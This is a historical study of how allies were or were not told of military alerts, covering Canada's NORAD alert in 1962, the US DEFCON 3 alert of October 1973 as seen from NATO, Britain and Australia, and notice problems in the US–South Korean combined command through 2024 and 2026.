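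Harkness kept his order from Parliament as well as from Diefenbaker. When an opposition member asked on 23 October whether the NORAD units were on alert, he replied that "by and large the answer to that question is no". This was barely defensible, since nobody had proclaimed an alert and a few of its measures were missing. Diefenbaker, meanwhile, spent two days chairing a debate on a step that his forces had already largely taken. When he gave his approval on 24 October, Harkness did not mention the earlier order, and Diefenbaker's memoirs deny that Harkness ever gave it.

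It is uncertain who gave the formal approval. The ministers Ghent interviewed remembered no cabinet decision, only Diefenbaker telling Harkness to go ahead. But Gladman and Archambault quote an American telegram of 24 October reporting that the cabinet secretary, Robert Bryce, had said in confidence that the cabinet had authorised the step, for the NORAD air units only. Bryce may have been speaking loosely, or he may not have wanted to tell an ambassador that the cabinet was still divided. Ghent's version seems more likely, because Harkness and the ministers who opposed him had no shared reason to forget a vote.

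### Why approval took two days

Diefenbaker blamed the delay on late notice. In January 1963 he asked the Commons how Canada could have acted at the same time as its partner with "no knowledge beyond an hour and a half prior to the speech". This may not have been quite true, because in Sayle's account word of the missiles reached him through the CIA lunch before Merchant did. Ghent thought that anything he had heard must have been very vague, and Merchant saw no sign at their meeting that he knew. Either way, he had not been told what the Americans would do about the missiles, and he had to respond to the blockade and alert.

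Late notice better explains Canada's delay on the first evening than over the next two days, when a lack of information did more damage. Only the three ministers at Merchant's briefing had seen the photographs. Most of the others relied on television and newspapers, and many already believed that Washington exaggerated the threat from Cuba. Kennedy had promised to keep Diefenbaker informed, but neither he nor his secretaries of state and defence contacted their Canadian counterparts during the crisis. The chairman of the American chiefs spoke to Miller once, and the NORAD staffs talked constantly, so the cabinet got its news through the military, which some ministers distrusted. Diefenbaker changed his mind on 24 October after Harkness brought him word of DEFCON 2 and new intelligence about Soviet preparations. He might have done so sooner if Washington had kept him informed.

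A second explanation, that the agreement was too vague, is weakened by the 1959 readiness agreement, which called for talks between the chiefs and parallel talks between the political authorities. This was more definite than the informal "agreed procedure" Ghent describes, under which the president and prime minister would discuss the "risks and repercussions" of a joint alert. Ghent notes that Washington did not follow that procedure. In October 1962 the chiefs talked briefly, but the political talks did not take place. Unless the two governments had decided that a nuclear confrontation over Cuba lacked overriding political significance, the United States failed to follow a fairly clear procedure.

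The main confusion was in Ottawa, about who could approve an alert on Canada's behalf. Gladman and Archambault argue that existing rules answered this question, but everyone missed them. In June 1959 the Canadian chiefs had adopted two "states of military vigilance", Discreet and Ready, for use before any formal alert. Ready was the equivalent of DEFCON 3 and included extra protection for bases, cancelled leave and manned alternate headquarters. According to an army planning document of February 1960, an amendment of 21 December 1959 added both states to the defence department's War Book. The chiefs could order either one and had only to inform the minister. On this reading, they could have matched the American alert on the evening of 22 October without asking the cabinet, and bad advice from Miller caused two days of what Gladman and Archambault call "needless debate".

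There is a good case that the old War Book was still in force, although Ghent and others had denied it. It was the one "currently in use" according to a memorandum of August 1961, and a government is unlikely to withdraw its only emergency plan while it argues over a replacement.

Their conclusion is harder to accept. The charge against Miller rests on Harkness's papers, which say that Miller raised the legal doubt. Ghent, who interviewed both men, says Harkness raised it. Miller had also been deputy defence minister when the chiefs adopted the vigilance states, so if he had forgotten them, the power existed mainly on paper. An amendment to a departmental War Book does not show that the cabinet had agreed to give up the decision, and the historian Sean Maloney found no sign that the chiefs had ever asked it to. When a cabinet committee finally approved the vigilance states in principle on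 25 October, it required the defence minister to get the prime minister's approval before declaring Ready. Gladman and Archambault regard this condition as a step backwards, but it was also the clearest statement Canada's politicians had made of what they wanted. The 1959 agreement with Washington also obliged the chiefs to consult their political authorities in a case like this one, so an order from the chiefs alone might have broken the agreement even if it satisfied the War Book.

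Diefenbaker distrusted Kennedy. In May 1962, in what Merchant called a "tirade", he had threatened to publish an internal American memorandum that Kennedy's party had left behind in Ottawa. He also distrusted his own generals, and the small cabinet committee on defence had met only once that year before the crisis. All this made a calm discussion less likely, but it does not explain why about half the cabinet was undecided on 23 October. Many of those ministers were angry that Washington had not consulted them, and some told Ghent that even a token effort to consult them would have satisfied them.

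Fear of provoking Moscow seems to have been the main reason for the delay, although the lack of consultation gave the delay much of its support in cabinet. Diefenbaker and Green thought that a Canadian alert could make a dangerous situation worse, and they had said much the same about Sky Hawk in 1959. They also worried that an alert would lead Washington to ask to move nuclear-armed interceptors to Canadian bases, when the government had not decided whether to allow nuclear weapons on its soil. Peter Haydon, a retired naval officer whose 1993 book is the standard account, also concluded that Diefenbaker held back for deliberate political reasons and not out of indecision. Diefenbaker could hardly admit afterwards that part of the cabinet had thought an alert unwise, because Kennedy's firmness appeared to have worked and a poll in early November found that 79 per cent of Canadians approved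 of it. It was safer for him to complain about the lack of consultation.

The delay did the United States little harm in air defence or at sea, because Harkness and the navy did not wait. It may have done more harm where only ministers could act. American officials later complained that they had asked to make 640 flights over Canada with nuclear weapons and that after four days Ottawa had allowed eight. Harkness denied this.

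Whether Harkness's order broke civilian control of the armed forces is still in dispute. Featherstone argues that it did not, because the forces acted on the instructions of a civilian minister. This clears most of the officers, though not the naval chief, who acted before he had approval. It is a weaker defence of Harkness, who had asked the prime minister, been refused, and gone ahead anyway. He was probably right about the danger, and he had an urgent request from an ally. But Diefenbaker was entitled to refuse, and he could not call off an alert he did not know about.

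### Norstad and Macmillan

The United States also wanted a NATO alert that week. General Lauris Norstad, the American officer who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, took the request to Macmillan on the evening of 22 October. For Britain, a formal alert would have required a royal proclamation and a call-up of reservists. Macmillan wrote in his notes that Britain "would not repeat not agree at this stage", and he told Norstad that mobilisation had sometimes caused war. Norstad agreed and expected other NATO governments to feel the same. The next day he reported that he had persuaded Washington to be "more reasonable". Britain took only some precautions in the Royal Air Force.

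Macmillan's refusal did him no harm in Washington. He had received three days' warning and a long explanation of why Kennedy had to decide alone, and Kennedy telephoned him repeatedly after the speech. He also supported the blockade in public, which Diefenbaker was slower to do. Norstad had put his request to Macmillan before NATO's forces moved, and was willing to carry the answer back. When the request reached Ottawa, however, the American half of NORAD was already at DEFCON 3, so the cabinet could decide only whether to raise the Canadian half's alert level too.

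Macmillan's caution also strengthened the Canadian ministers who wanted to wait. Prime Minister Diefenbaker had telephoned him for advice on an American request about NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, and asked how Britain was responding. By Ghent's account, Macmillan told him that Britain had not gone on alert and that further mobilisation might look like provocation. One earlier historian doubted that Macmillan said this, and Macmillan declined to discuss it when Ghent wrote to him in 1974, but Macmillan's published notes express the same view.

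Washington could say that it had sent Ottawa an envoy, a letter and the photographs before Kennedy spoke, and that the two countries' chiefs had stayed in touch. Formally, this was close to consultation, but Canadian ministers had only a few hours before their own officers, who worked with the Americans every day and shared their view of the danger, began to act without them. The two governments did not change the NORAD agreement until 1975, after another American alert had surprised Ottawa. Under the new terms, Canadian forces would no longer go on alert at American command.

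## The American alert of October 1973 and the allies told afterwards

In October 1973 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3 again, this time over a war in the Middle East. Most of NATO learned of the alert more than seven hours after the order went out, and the British prime minister seems to have found out from the news. In 1962, London and Ottawa had at least heard about the blockade of Cuba before Kennedy announced it.

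### The night of 24–25 October

Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October. A ceasefire began on 22 October, but Israeli troops then surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, bore some of the responsibility because he had told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight while he was flying home.

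Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, then appealed for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev (1973) took up the idea in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, proposing that the two countries send troops together. If Nixon would not, Brezhnev added, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

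Nixon did not see the letter that night. The Watergate scandal had left him distraught, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, advised against waking him. According to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the Pentagon's official history, Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and a handful of other officials made the decisions in the White House Situation Room. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned them that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift to Egypt had also stopped, which might mean the Soviets were preparing the aircraft to carry troops.

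The times below come from that history, from Burr's *The October War and U.S. Policy* (2003), and from the Office of the Historian's State Department document collection, *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. London and Brussels were five hours ahead of Washington.

| Washington | London and Brussels | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7:05 p.m. | 12:05 a.m. | The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, tells Kissinger that Moscow will back a UN resolution to send American and Soviet troops |
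| 9:35 p.m. | 2:35 a.m. | Dobrynin reads Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger over the telephone |
| 10:40 p.m. | 3:40 a.m. | The meeting in the Situation Room begins |
| 11:41 p.m. | 4:41 a.m. | Moorer orders DEFCON 3 worldwide |
| 11:55 p.m. | 4:55 a.m. | A message goes to Sadat to talk him out of inviting Soviet troops |
| After midnight | After 5 a.m. | The group orders aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean and alerts the 82nd Airborne Division |
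| 5:40 a.m. | 10:40 a.m. | A reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name reaches the Soviet embassy; Kissinger then cables the American mission to NATO |
| After 6:41 a.m. | After 11:41 a.m. | The NATO allies learn of the alert |
| 8:00 a.m. | 1:00 p.m. | Kissinger briefs Nixon, who approves what the group has done |
| Noon | 5:00 p.m. | Kissinger holds a press conference |

Burr puts Dobrynin's call conveying the letter slightly later, just before 10 p.m. Either way, the group ordered the alert roughly two hours after first hearing the threat.

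During the alert, the Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft, missile silo crews increased their preparedness, and commanders cancelled leave and training. The group also recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam in case the Soviet government did not notice the other measures.

Soviet leaders noticed the alert at once. They had no intention of sending troops, despite American fears, and had not expected a military response. Burr, drawing on a former Soviet official, describes the threat of unilateral action as a bluff that Brezhnev had added himself. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues now wanted to mobilise Soviet forces, but he refused. If he had agreed, European governments might have seen the Soviet Union preparing for war before they knew that US forces had gone on alert first.

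Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert quiet, and Moorer assured him this was possible. Schlesinger found the idea preposterous, because the air defence forces consisted largely of reservists, whose families would get telephone calls ordering the reservists back to base. He was right, and Kissinger learned from the radio that the news was out. Dobrynin (1973), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, noted that the radio was already reporting the alert, at bases in Europe as well as America, before Kissinger's deputy rang him.

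### What London knew

The Pentagon history states that of all the NATO allies "only Britain had been consulted beforehand". The British evidence doesn't bear this out.

On 7 November the foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told the House of Commons that he had learned of the alert "early on the morning of 25th October". Moorer's order went out at 4:41 a.m. London time, so he could just possibly have known beforehand, but he did not claim that. According to Hansard (1973), the official record of debates, when an opposition MP put it to him that the Americans had acted without consulting Britain, he did not dispute it and talked instead about that week's NATO meetings.

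Edward Heath, the British prime minister, learned of the alert from news reports several hours later, according to *Heath angry at Nixon over nuclear threat to Soviets*, an Irish Times report on his released papers. He was sitting in the Commons next to Douglas-Home, who was about to make a statement on the crisis. Kissinger had apparently misled Lord Cromer, the British ambassador in Washington. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found out about the alert independently but did not tell Downing Street or the Foreign Office because its staff assumed that both already knew.

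Douglas-Home and Heath could both have been telling the truth. Cromer may have reported early that morning that American forces were taking some precautions, without knowing that they had gone on a worldwide nuclear alert. Douglas-Home would then have known about the precautions but had nothing alarming to tell Heath. This would also explain Douglas-Home's odd answers in Parliament. On 25 October he told MPs that he did not have the information. When the MP Tom Driberg reminded him of this in November, he said he had meant that he did not have enough information.

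A vague or misleading message through Cromer remains the more likely explanation, because it is hard to believe that Douglas-Home knew the full scale of the alert and kept it from the prime minister all morning. Still, he went on to tell Driberg that Kissinger had been about to explain the alert to the press, and that "the Americans must announce their own alert, not I", which sounds as if he knew more than he had let on.

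Kissinger had an adequate channel to Heath. The Nixon Library's transcript *Telcon Lord Cromer* (1973) records that he telephoned Cromer on 6 October, the day the war began, to explain the American strategy, and added that it was "for the Prime Minister only". Kissinger could have sent Heath a plain account of the alert in the same way. GCHQ's silence was a purely British failure, much like the delays inside Ottawa in 1958.

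Better notice would have spared Heath some embarrassment but would not have satisfied him, because he also objected to the alert itself and to the lack of consultation. He wrote at the time that he failed to see how anything the Soviet leaders had done required a worldwide nuclear alert. He complained that a president in Nixon's position had gone so far "without consultation with his allies bound to be directly involved in the consequences". Some of the forces on alert were stationed in Britain.

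In public his government took the opposite line. When the Labour MP R. C. Mitchell asked for an undertaking that American forces in Britain would never again go on nuclear alert without British permission, Douglas-Home declined to give one. There would be consultation if the bases "were to be used for any purpose", he said, but the Americans had to be free to alert their forces, "just as we might in certain circumstances". This was consistent with the 1958 procedures on British bases, which covered launching an attack but not preparing for one. It also left Britain with no right to be told of an alert, which would normally come before an attack.

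The 1958 procedures called for the president and the prime minister to speak to each other personally, but nobody had planned for a night when the president's staff would not wake him. Even if Heath had telephoned, he would have been talking to Kissinger. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Schlesinger told reporters afterwards that American forces had initially gone on alert without Nixon's knowledge. Nixon, who was trying to save his presidency, had claimed at his own press conference that he gave the order.

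### The complaints in NATO and Kissinger's defence

Kissinger informed the rest of the alliance through a cable to Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, on the morning of 25 October. He outlined the night's events and asked Rumsfeld to brief the secretary general, Joseph Luns, and the allies' permanent representatives on the alert measures. He asked them to keep the information "totally confidential" to avoid a public confrontation with Moscow. Burr points out that the cable did not specifically mention the change of DEFCON. The notice was therefore late and lacked the most important fact, which the allies soon heard on the radio.

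The NATO Council discussed the alert on 26 October in two sessions that Rumsfeld called "somewhat tense". The French representative, François de Rose, was the most outspoken of several critics. André de Staercke of Belgium had been complaining about the lack of consultation since mid-October. Rumsfeld was surprisingly sympathetic to the allies. He reported that most of them felt embarrassed at knowing so little about the American talks with Moscow, and that going seven hours without notice of the alert had "made [them] to feel irrelevant". He recommended that Washington act soon to address this.

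Kissinger had already answered the French ambassador in Washington, Jacques Kosciusko-Morizet, who had complained that the United States consulted France on neither the alert nor its latest move at the United Nations. Kissinger called Brezhnev's letter a "totally shocking thing" and said that events had forced a rapid decision. He conceded that "perhaps we should have told you", but said that the Europeans had behaved in this crisis "not as friends but as hostile powers" and had not once supported the United States.

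The shortage of time is a fair reason for not consulting a whole alliance before the alert order at 11:41 p.m., but it does not explain the delay afterwards. The officials in the Situation Room thought that Soviet troops might start arriving in Egypt the next morning, and it was the middle of the night in Europe. Yet fourteen minutes after the order, Washington sent a message to Sadat, who was at war with an American client. The reply to Brezhnev followed five and three-quarter hours later, and Kissinger cabled Rumsfeld only after that. If he had waited until eight o'clock in Brussels to tell the allies, they would still have heard more than three and a half hours earlier than they did.

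Kissinger's second argument undermines his first. If the allies' behaviour was a reason for not telling them, then he had a choice, and lack of time was not what stopped him. His accusation was also inaccurate. West Germany had resisted Arab pressure to stop the United States from using German bases for its airlift to Israel. It objected only after the ceasefire, when it discovered that Israeli ships were loading American munitions at Bremerhaven. Washington had not told Bonn about the ships either. Portugal had let the airlift use the airfield at Lajes, in the Azores. But Kissinger's complaint had some basis. Moorer told the meeting that Lajes was the only airfield the United States could count on if it had to send combat troops, so the officials expected little from their allies and may have seen little point in inviting their objections.

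The West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, suggested to Kissinger on 26 October that the allies' policies would diverge less if information came faster. Kissinger agreed that they might, "unless our underlying philosophies were divergent". Both were partly right. Many European governments saw a war over Israel and feared for their oil, while Kissinger saw a contest with Moscow, and an earlier cable would not have changed that. But in the week of the alert nobody could tell how much of the quarrel came from different interests and how much from the allies not being told sooner.

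By the evening of 25 October the UN Security Council had adopted a new ceasefire resolution and the danger had passed. Kissinger still told Schlesinger to keep the alert going until midnight, so that it would not look as though they had staged it to pressure the Council. During those hours the allies knew about the alert and could have asked for it to end, but they had lost the chance to influence whether it began, or how far it went, by early that morning.

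### North West Cape

Australia, an American ally outside NATO, had its own reason to care about American alerts. At North West Cape in Western Australia, the United States Navy ran a very low frequency radio station that could reach submerged submarines, some of which carried nuclear missiles. The Nautilus Institute's *Naval Communication Station Harold E. Holt (North West Cape)* judges that the station would have been a high-priority target for Soviet nuclear weapons until 1982.

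The 1963 agreement allowed the United States to "establish, maintain and operate" the station (Federal Register of Legislation, 1963). It gave Australia no control over the messages passing through the station and no access to their contents. The Labor Party, which came to power under Gough Whitlam in December 1972, had attacked these terms in opposition as an infringement of sovereignty. It therefore wanted to renegotiate before the alert of October 1973, although the alert illustrated its objections well.

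It is uncertain whether Moorer's order went through North West Cape. In *Defence Policy-Making*, Tange (2008), the civil servant who ran Australia's defence department at the time, explains that the Americans deliberately kept several channels for their commands, so that not every command would pass through the station. If this one did, the Australians could not have read it. The Australian government could therefore learn of an alert only from American officials, its own intelligence or the news, and it is unclear whether anybody in Washington told Canberra that night.

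Lance Barnard, the Australian defence minister, went to Washington in January 1974 to renegotiate the agreement with Schlesinger. *Aust. control at Cape* (1974), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that an Australian would become deputy commander and that 35 Australian servicemen would take up key positions covering "all operational aspects of the station". Despite the headline, the United States Navy would keep sole control of its own communications centre, which was the part that mattered to anyone worried about alerts.

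On 21 March 1974 Whitlam and the American ambassador, Marshall Green, signed the notes that put these arrangements into the agreement. Whitlam's press statement, in PM Transcripts' *Amendment of the North West Cape Agreement* (1974), lists three amendments:

- The armed forces of the two countries would operate the station as a joint facility.
- The United States would give up most of its exclusive rights to the land, keeping them for a single communications building.
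- Australia's share of the costs would have a limit.

None of the three amendments that Whitlam announced obliged the United States to tell Australia about an alert, either before or after it happened. If Schlesinger gave Barnard any assurance about warnings during their talks, it was not one of those amendments.

The amendments needed legislation and a further exchange of documents before they could take effect. The Parliament of Australia's *United States Naval Communication Station Agreement Act 1975* (1975) received assent on 10 September 1975, almost eighteen months after the signing.

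Tange thought it was reasonable for the Americans to keep their coded commands to themselves. He had little sympathy for Labor's complaint, which seemed to him largely symbolic, since Washington had renounced any intention of striking first with nuclear weapons. Bill Hayden, a later Labor leader, feared that the United States might adopt a strategy of fighting a nuclear war and use Australian territory to relay the orders. Kim Beazley, Labor's defence minister in the 1980s, replied that so large a change would require rebuilding American forces, which Australia and everyone else would see coming.

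Beazley's answer deals with slow changes in strategy. It doesn't help when a government changes its alert posture, which it can do in an evening with existing forces, as the United States did in October 1973. An Australian deputy commander on the base might have noticed that the Americans were unusually busy, but he could not have told Canberra why.

### What NATO promised afterwards

The United States had not broken any NATO rule by raising its alert without telling the Council. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons, describes consultation in the alliance as voluntary. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty calls for it whenever a member considers its territory, independence or security threatened, but in several crises "consultation" had meant telling the others about a decision already taken. In 1962 Washington had agreed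 to consult the Council before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted. In more detailed guidelines adopted in Athens that year, NATO members promised to consult before any nuclear response to a limited or ambiguous attack, expected to do so after a large conventional one, and accepted that there might be hardly any consultation after a nuclear one. These commitments covered only the use of nuclear weapons, so they did not apply to a move to DEFCON 3.

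The first steps to improve consultation were informal. NATO defence ministers met in The Hague in early November 1973, and Douglas-Home told the Commons that the alliance had discussed the matter and that Luns had found the consultations satisfactory. In the same debate, an MP mentioned that Nixon had written to the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, promising fuller consultation. Douglas-Home did not answer when asked whether Britain had sought the same promise. Any such promise lasted at most until Nixon resigned in August 1974, unless his successor chose to honour it.

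The NATO Council issued its Declaration on Atlantic Relations at Ottawa on 19 June 1974. The allies resolved to keep each other fully informed and to strengthen frank and timely consultation. They also recognised that events in other parts of the world could affect their common interests, which was the declaration's closest reference to the quarrel over the Middle East. The declaration acknowledged that British and French nuclear forces contributed to the alliance's deterrent, a point of some importance to Paris.

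The declaration was a political statement with no legal force. Each government would decide for itself what was timely and which matters were of common interest. The declaration did not require notice of a DEFCON change, set a deadline in hours, or name an office that had to send the message. An American official in a future crisis could have repeated every step of 24 October and argued that he had complied. The declaration was still of some use to an aggrieved ally, who could quote it in a dispute with another member. Even under the NORAD terms that Canada obtained in 1975, Ottawa would not have learned of an American alert any sooner.

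Nine years after Ottawa, the British government had to think about American alerts again, because the United States was about to base cruise missiles in Britain. Crews would normally drive the missiles away from their bases before firing them, so moving them in a crisis would be public and alarming. British officials wanted the prime minister to agree before the missiles were moved. The Americans resisted, arguing that moving a weapon to keep it safe was different from using it and was a matter for commanders. They could cite long-standing arrangements that allowed American aircraft to disperse or take off without the president and the prime minister speaking first.

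NATO's alert procedures provided for consulting London before a commander received authority to disperse the missiles, except when a nuclear attack appeared imminent. The British accepted this, and in the agreement of May 1983 the two governments left the movement of the missiles to "agreed NATO procedures". London still had no more right to be consulted about an alert of the aircraft than it had in 1973.

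## South Korea and the United States under one combined command

The Combined Forces Command, like NORAD, answers to two governments, and neither South Korea nor the United States can raise its alert level alone. Britain never obtained a joint command of this kind. But in 1979 and again in 2024, South Korean troops moved on Seoul without anyone telling the American general who leads the command.

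### Who commands which forces

The two governments set up the command in 1978 to deter or defeat an attack on South Korea. An American general leads it with a Korean deputy, under a Military Committee headed by the chairmen of both countries' joint chiefs of staff. The fullest public explanation of its rules is the United States Information Service's *United States Government Statement on the Events in Kwangju* (1989), which answered questions from a committee of the Korean National Assembly.

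Each government keeps command of its own forces at all times. It places selected units under the combined commander's operational control, so he can order their movements and military action. Either government can take its units back by notifying him. He "can neither approve nor disapprove" the withdrawal, and may only point out how it would affect South Korea's defences. The two governments considered it desirable to consult before withdrawing units, but did not require it. They also set no form for the notice, which could be a written or electronic message or, if time was short, a spoken one.

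Until 1994, the American general who led the combined command controlled its assigned Korean units in peacetime as well as in war. That year, peacetime control passed to South Korea's joint chiefs, according to the Nautilus Institute's *CFC Command Relationships Orientation* (2012). The Korean army has since been able to move most of its troops in peacetime without first withdrawing them from the combined command's control, so it now rarely has to notify the combined commander.

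### DEFCON and WATCHCON

On the Korean peninsula, a change of DEFCON also changes who commands some South Korean units. The normal level is DEFCON 4 because the 1950–53 war ended in an armistice, not a peace treaty. At DEFCON 3, designated South Korean units pass to the combined commander, and others join him only at higher levels of alert. He can recommend the move to DEFCON 3, but both governments, in practice both presidents, have to approve it.

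WATCHCON, short for watch condition, is a separate scale for how closely the allies' intelligence staffs watch North Korea, and it also runs down to 1, the most serious level. Intelligence officials from both countries agree on a change, which may bring in more analysts and reconnaissance flights but doesn't move combat units or change who controls the troops. After North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009, the allies went from WATCHCON 3 to WATCHCON 2 but stayed at DEFCON 4. British officials had made a similar distinction between intelligence alerts and operational alerts in 1955.

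### The alert of August 1976

Before 1978, South Korean forces were commanded by the American general who headed the United Nations Command, and he took his orders from Washington. On 18 August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers, Arthur Bonifas and Mark Barrett, in a dispute over trimming a poplar in the demilitarised zone. American and South Korean forces went to DEFCON 3. Three days after the killings, a large allied force protected the engineers who cut the tree down.

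The American commander, General Richard Stilwell, discussed the response with President Park Chung Hee, who supported it. South Korea knew about the alert because its own troops had to carry it out. But Park's influence depended on his dealings with Stilwell and Washington, because the Americans did not yet need the approval of a joint body.

### The coup of 12 December 1979

The notification rule worked the first time it mattered. After an assassin killed Park on 26 October 1979, the Korean army told the combined command that it was taking back several units, including the 20th Infantry Division, to guard against disorder in Seoul. Control passed at 2:30 the next morning. The division's artillery returned to the command on 30 October and one of its three regiments on 28 November, but the American government later found no record that the other two came back.

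In late November, General John Wickham, the combined commander, heard of unrest among a group of senior Korean officers. Defence Minister Ro Jae Hyun and Wickham's Korean deputy dismissed it as rumour. Early in the evening of 12 December, an American command post in Seoul began reporting unusual troop movements. Wickham and the ambassador, William Gleysteen, went to its bunker and tried to piece together events from scattered reports of soldiers and gunfire. Ro joined them but knew little about what was happening.

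Major General Chun Doo Hwan and his allies were seizing control of the army and had sent troops to arrest its chief of staff. Commanders who supported them moved units that were under Wickham's control without first withdrawing them from his command or telling him. These units included parts of the 9th Division, which entered Seoul.

Wickham protested formally that night. He then refused to meet Chun and told the prime minister and the new defence minister that moving these troops without notice risked leaving South Korea unable to stop a North Korean attack. President Jimmy Carter wrote to the Korean president on 4 January 1980 that another such incident "would have serious consequences for our close cooperation". Wickham finally met Chun on 14 February and stressed the command's procedures, but reported afterwards that he wasn't certain he had made any impression.

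The breach gave Wickham a good reason to object. It was not an American general's place to choose South Korea's army chief, but he could fairly complain that someone had taken front-line troops from his command. The rule had little chance of preventing the coup, though, because Chun could not have notified a headquarters full of Korean officers without risking that someone would warn the people he was about to arrest.

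### Notice given before Kwangju

The Korean army did give notice the following spring, but this helped the United States little. On 16 May 1980, as Chun tightened his hold on power, the army told the combined command that it was taking back the 20th Division's artillery and another of its regiments. Wickham was in the United States, so his Korean deputy acknowledged the message and asked for replacements. At about 9:30 the next evening, the president's office told American officials that full martial law would begin just after midnight. It did not mention the plans to arrest opposition politicians and close the National Assembly.

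The army also sent special forces to the southern city of Kwangju, where they attacked civilians and provoked an uprising. The American government said in its 1989 statement that it had not known of this deployment beforehand. Special forces joined the combined command only at a higher alert level, so the army did not have to report where it sent them. On 20 May the army reported that it was moving parts of the 20th Division to Kwangju, although these were no longer under Wickham's control either. American officials attributed this courtesy to his protests after December.

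When the Korean authorities asked for their view, Wickham and Gleysteen reluctantly accepted that using the 20th Division would be better than using the special forces if negotiations failed. Gleysteen later said he had "approved" the move, though the United States had no power to veto it. Government-controlled radio in Kwangju went further and reported that Washington had approved sending the special forces. Knowing about the 20th Division's move had made the United States look responsible.

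Engel (2024), in *Making Amends*, traces the 1989 statement to the anti-American feeling that followed. The statement was therefore a defence of American conduct as well as a record of it. In *The Cherokee Files Reveal U.S. Policy Making During Kwangju*, the journalist Tim Shorrock argues that declassified documents contradict part of the statement, the claim that Washington did not know special forces were going to the city. The State Department has stood by its account. The dispute matters a good deal for American responsibility in May 1980, but less for the December coup, where American anger at the lack of notice is easy to believe.

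### Martial law on 3 December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television. A Pentagon spokesman, Major General Pat Ryder, told reporters that to his knowledge the United States had received no advance notice (Stars and Stripes, 2024). A spokesperson for American forces in Korea declined to tell The Korea Times (2024) whether those forces had received any.

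Philip Goldberg, the American ambassador, called the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, who did not answer. According to *Martial Law and the Future of U.S.-ROK Relations* (Lee, 2025), an official from Cho's ministry called Goldberg back and just read the martial law declaration aloud. When Goldberg reached someone in the president's office who appeared to know none of the details, he raised his voice. In Washington, the State Department contacted the Korean embassy, which had no more information. Cho later told a parliamentary committee that he had avoided the call because he did not want to mislead the United States.

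He may have had little to tell, even though that sounds like a poor excuse. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said the next day at the Aspen Security Forum (2024) that almost all the Korean officials Washington dealt with, including the foreign minister, "were themselves deeply surprised". Even General Park An-su, whom Yoon had put in charge of martial law, said he had learned of it from the president's announcement, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law commander unaware of situation until Yoon's public announcement* (2024).

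The operation involved 1,500 troops, more than 100 vehicles and 12 helicopters, according to defence ministry figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024). Nobody told the United States that the troops were moving. Lee adds that the martial law command put the entire Korean military on Alert Level 2. This level was on South Korea's own scale, not the DEFCON scale, so it did not need American approval. Ryder said he knew of no change in American force posture, although there were unverified reports that troops at Camp Humphreys, the main American base, were going on alert.

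Park reported in *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat* that an opposition lawmaker claimed the army had alerted special forces hours earlier for a "serious situation regarding North Korea". If the lawmaker was right, the army cited a North Korean threat as the reason for an alert without involving the combined command that exists to meet that threat.

Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said that with combined commands "there should have been notification". This is a reasonable expectation between allies. Even in 1980 the combined commander normally heard where all the combat forces on the peninsula were, including those he did not control. It is harder to show that Yoon broke a rule, because South Korea had controlled its own troops in peacetime for thirty years and so had no withdrawal from the combined command to report.

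That may be why American officials did not repeat Wickham's complaint. In public they objected mainly to martial law itself. In statements carried by The Washington Times (2024), the National Security Council said it was "seriously concerned" and later that it was relieved. Campbell said Yoon had "badly misjudged". By then the National Assembly had voted to end martial law and Yoon had given way.

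The United States also suspended talks on nuclear deterrence, The Korea Daily reported in *U.S.-South Korea nuclear deterrence talks put on hold*. The suspended diplomatic and security talks had resumed by late December, according to American Global Strategies' *How Yoon's martial law bid complicates U.S.–South Korea relations*. Washington had used a similar sanction in April 1980, when it postponed the annual meeting of defence ministers after Chun took over the Korean intelligence agency. Such a pause is an easy way to show displeasure, but it also interrupts the meetings where the allies could agree on better notice. The military channel had reopened sooner, by 12 December, when the acting defence minister held a video conference with the combined commander, General Paul LaCamera, according to Kim (2024) in *Tri-Command Commanding General's Conversation With Republic of Korea Acting Minister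 of Defense*.

### The Nuclear Consultative Group

Although the United States was the ally that wanted notice in 1979 and 2024, South Korea depends on Washington for notice about nuclear weapons. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea about any possible use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and the two governments agreed to maintain the communications needed for those consultations. They also created the Nuclear Consultative Group, where their officials discuss nuclear planning.

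The United States has promised to consult South Korea on the use of nuclear weapons, but the American president still decides alone. Like the 1962 undertaking to NATO, the promise does not cover alerts that might come before such use, so the United States could ready bombers or submarines outside Korea without breaking it.

The group's sixth meeting took place in Seoul on 11 June 2026. Officials reviewed the procedures for consulting in a nuclear crisis, according to VOA's *미한 핵협의그룹, 북한 비핵화 목표 재확인*. They also discussed how South Korea's conventional forces would support American nuclear missions and signed guidelines for protecting the information they share, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization*. The guidelines may make early notice more likely by easing fears of leaks. The seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December, according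 to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

### The transfer of wartime command

South Korea also wants one of its own generals to lead the combined command in war. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* describes principles for this transfer that both governments approved that year. The command would have a Korean commander and an American deputy, and both national authorities would continue to guide it.

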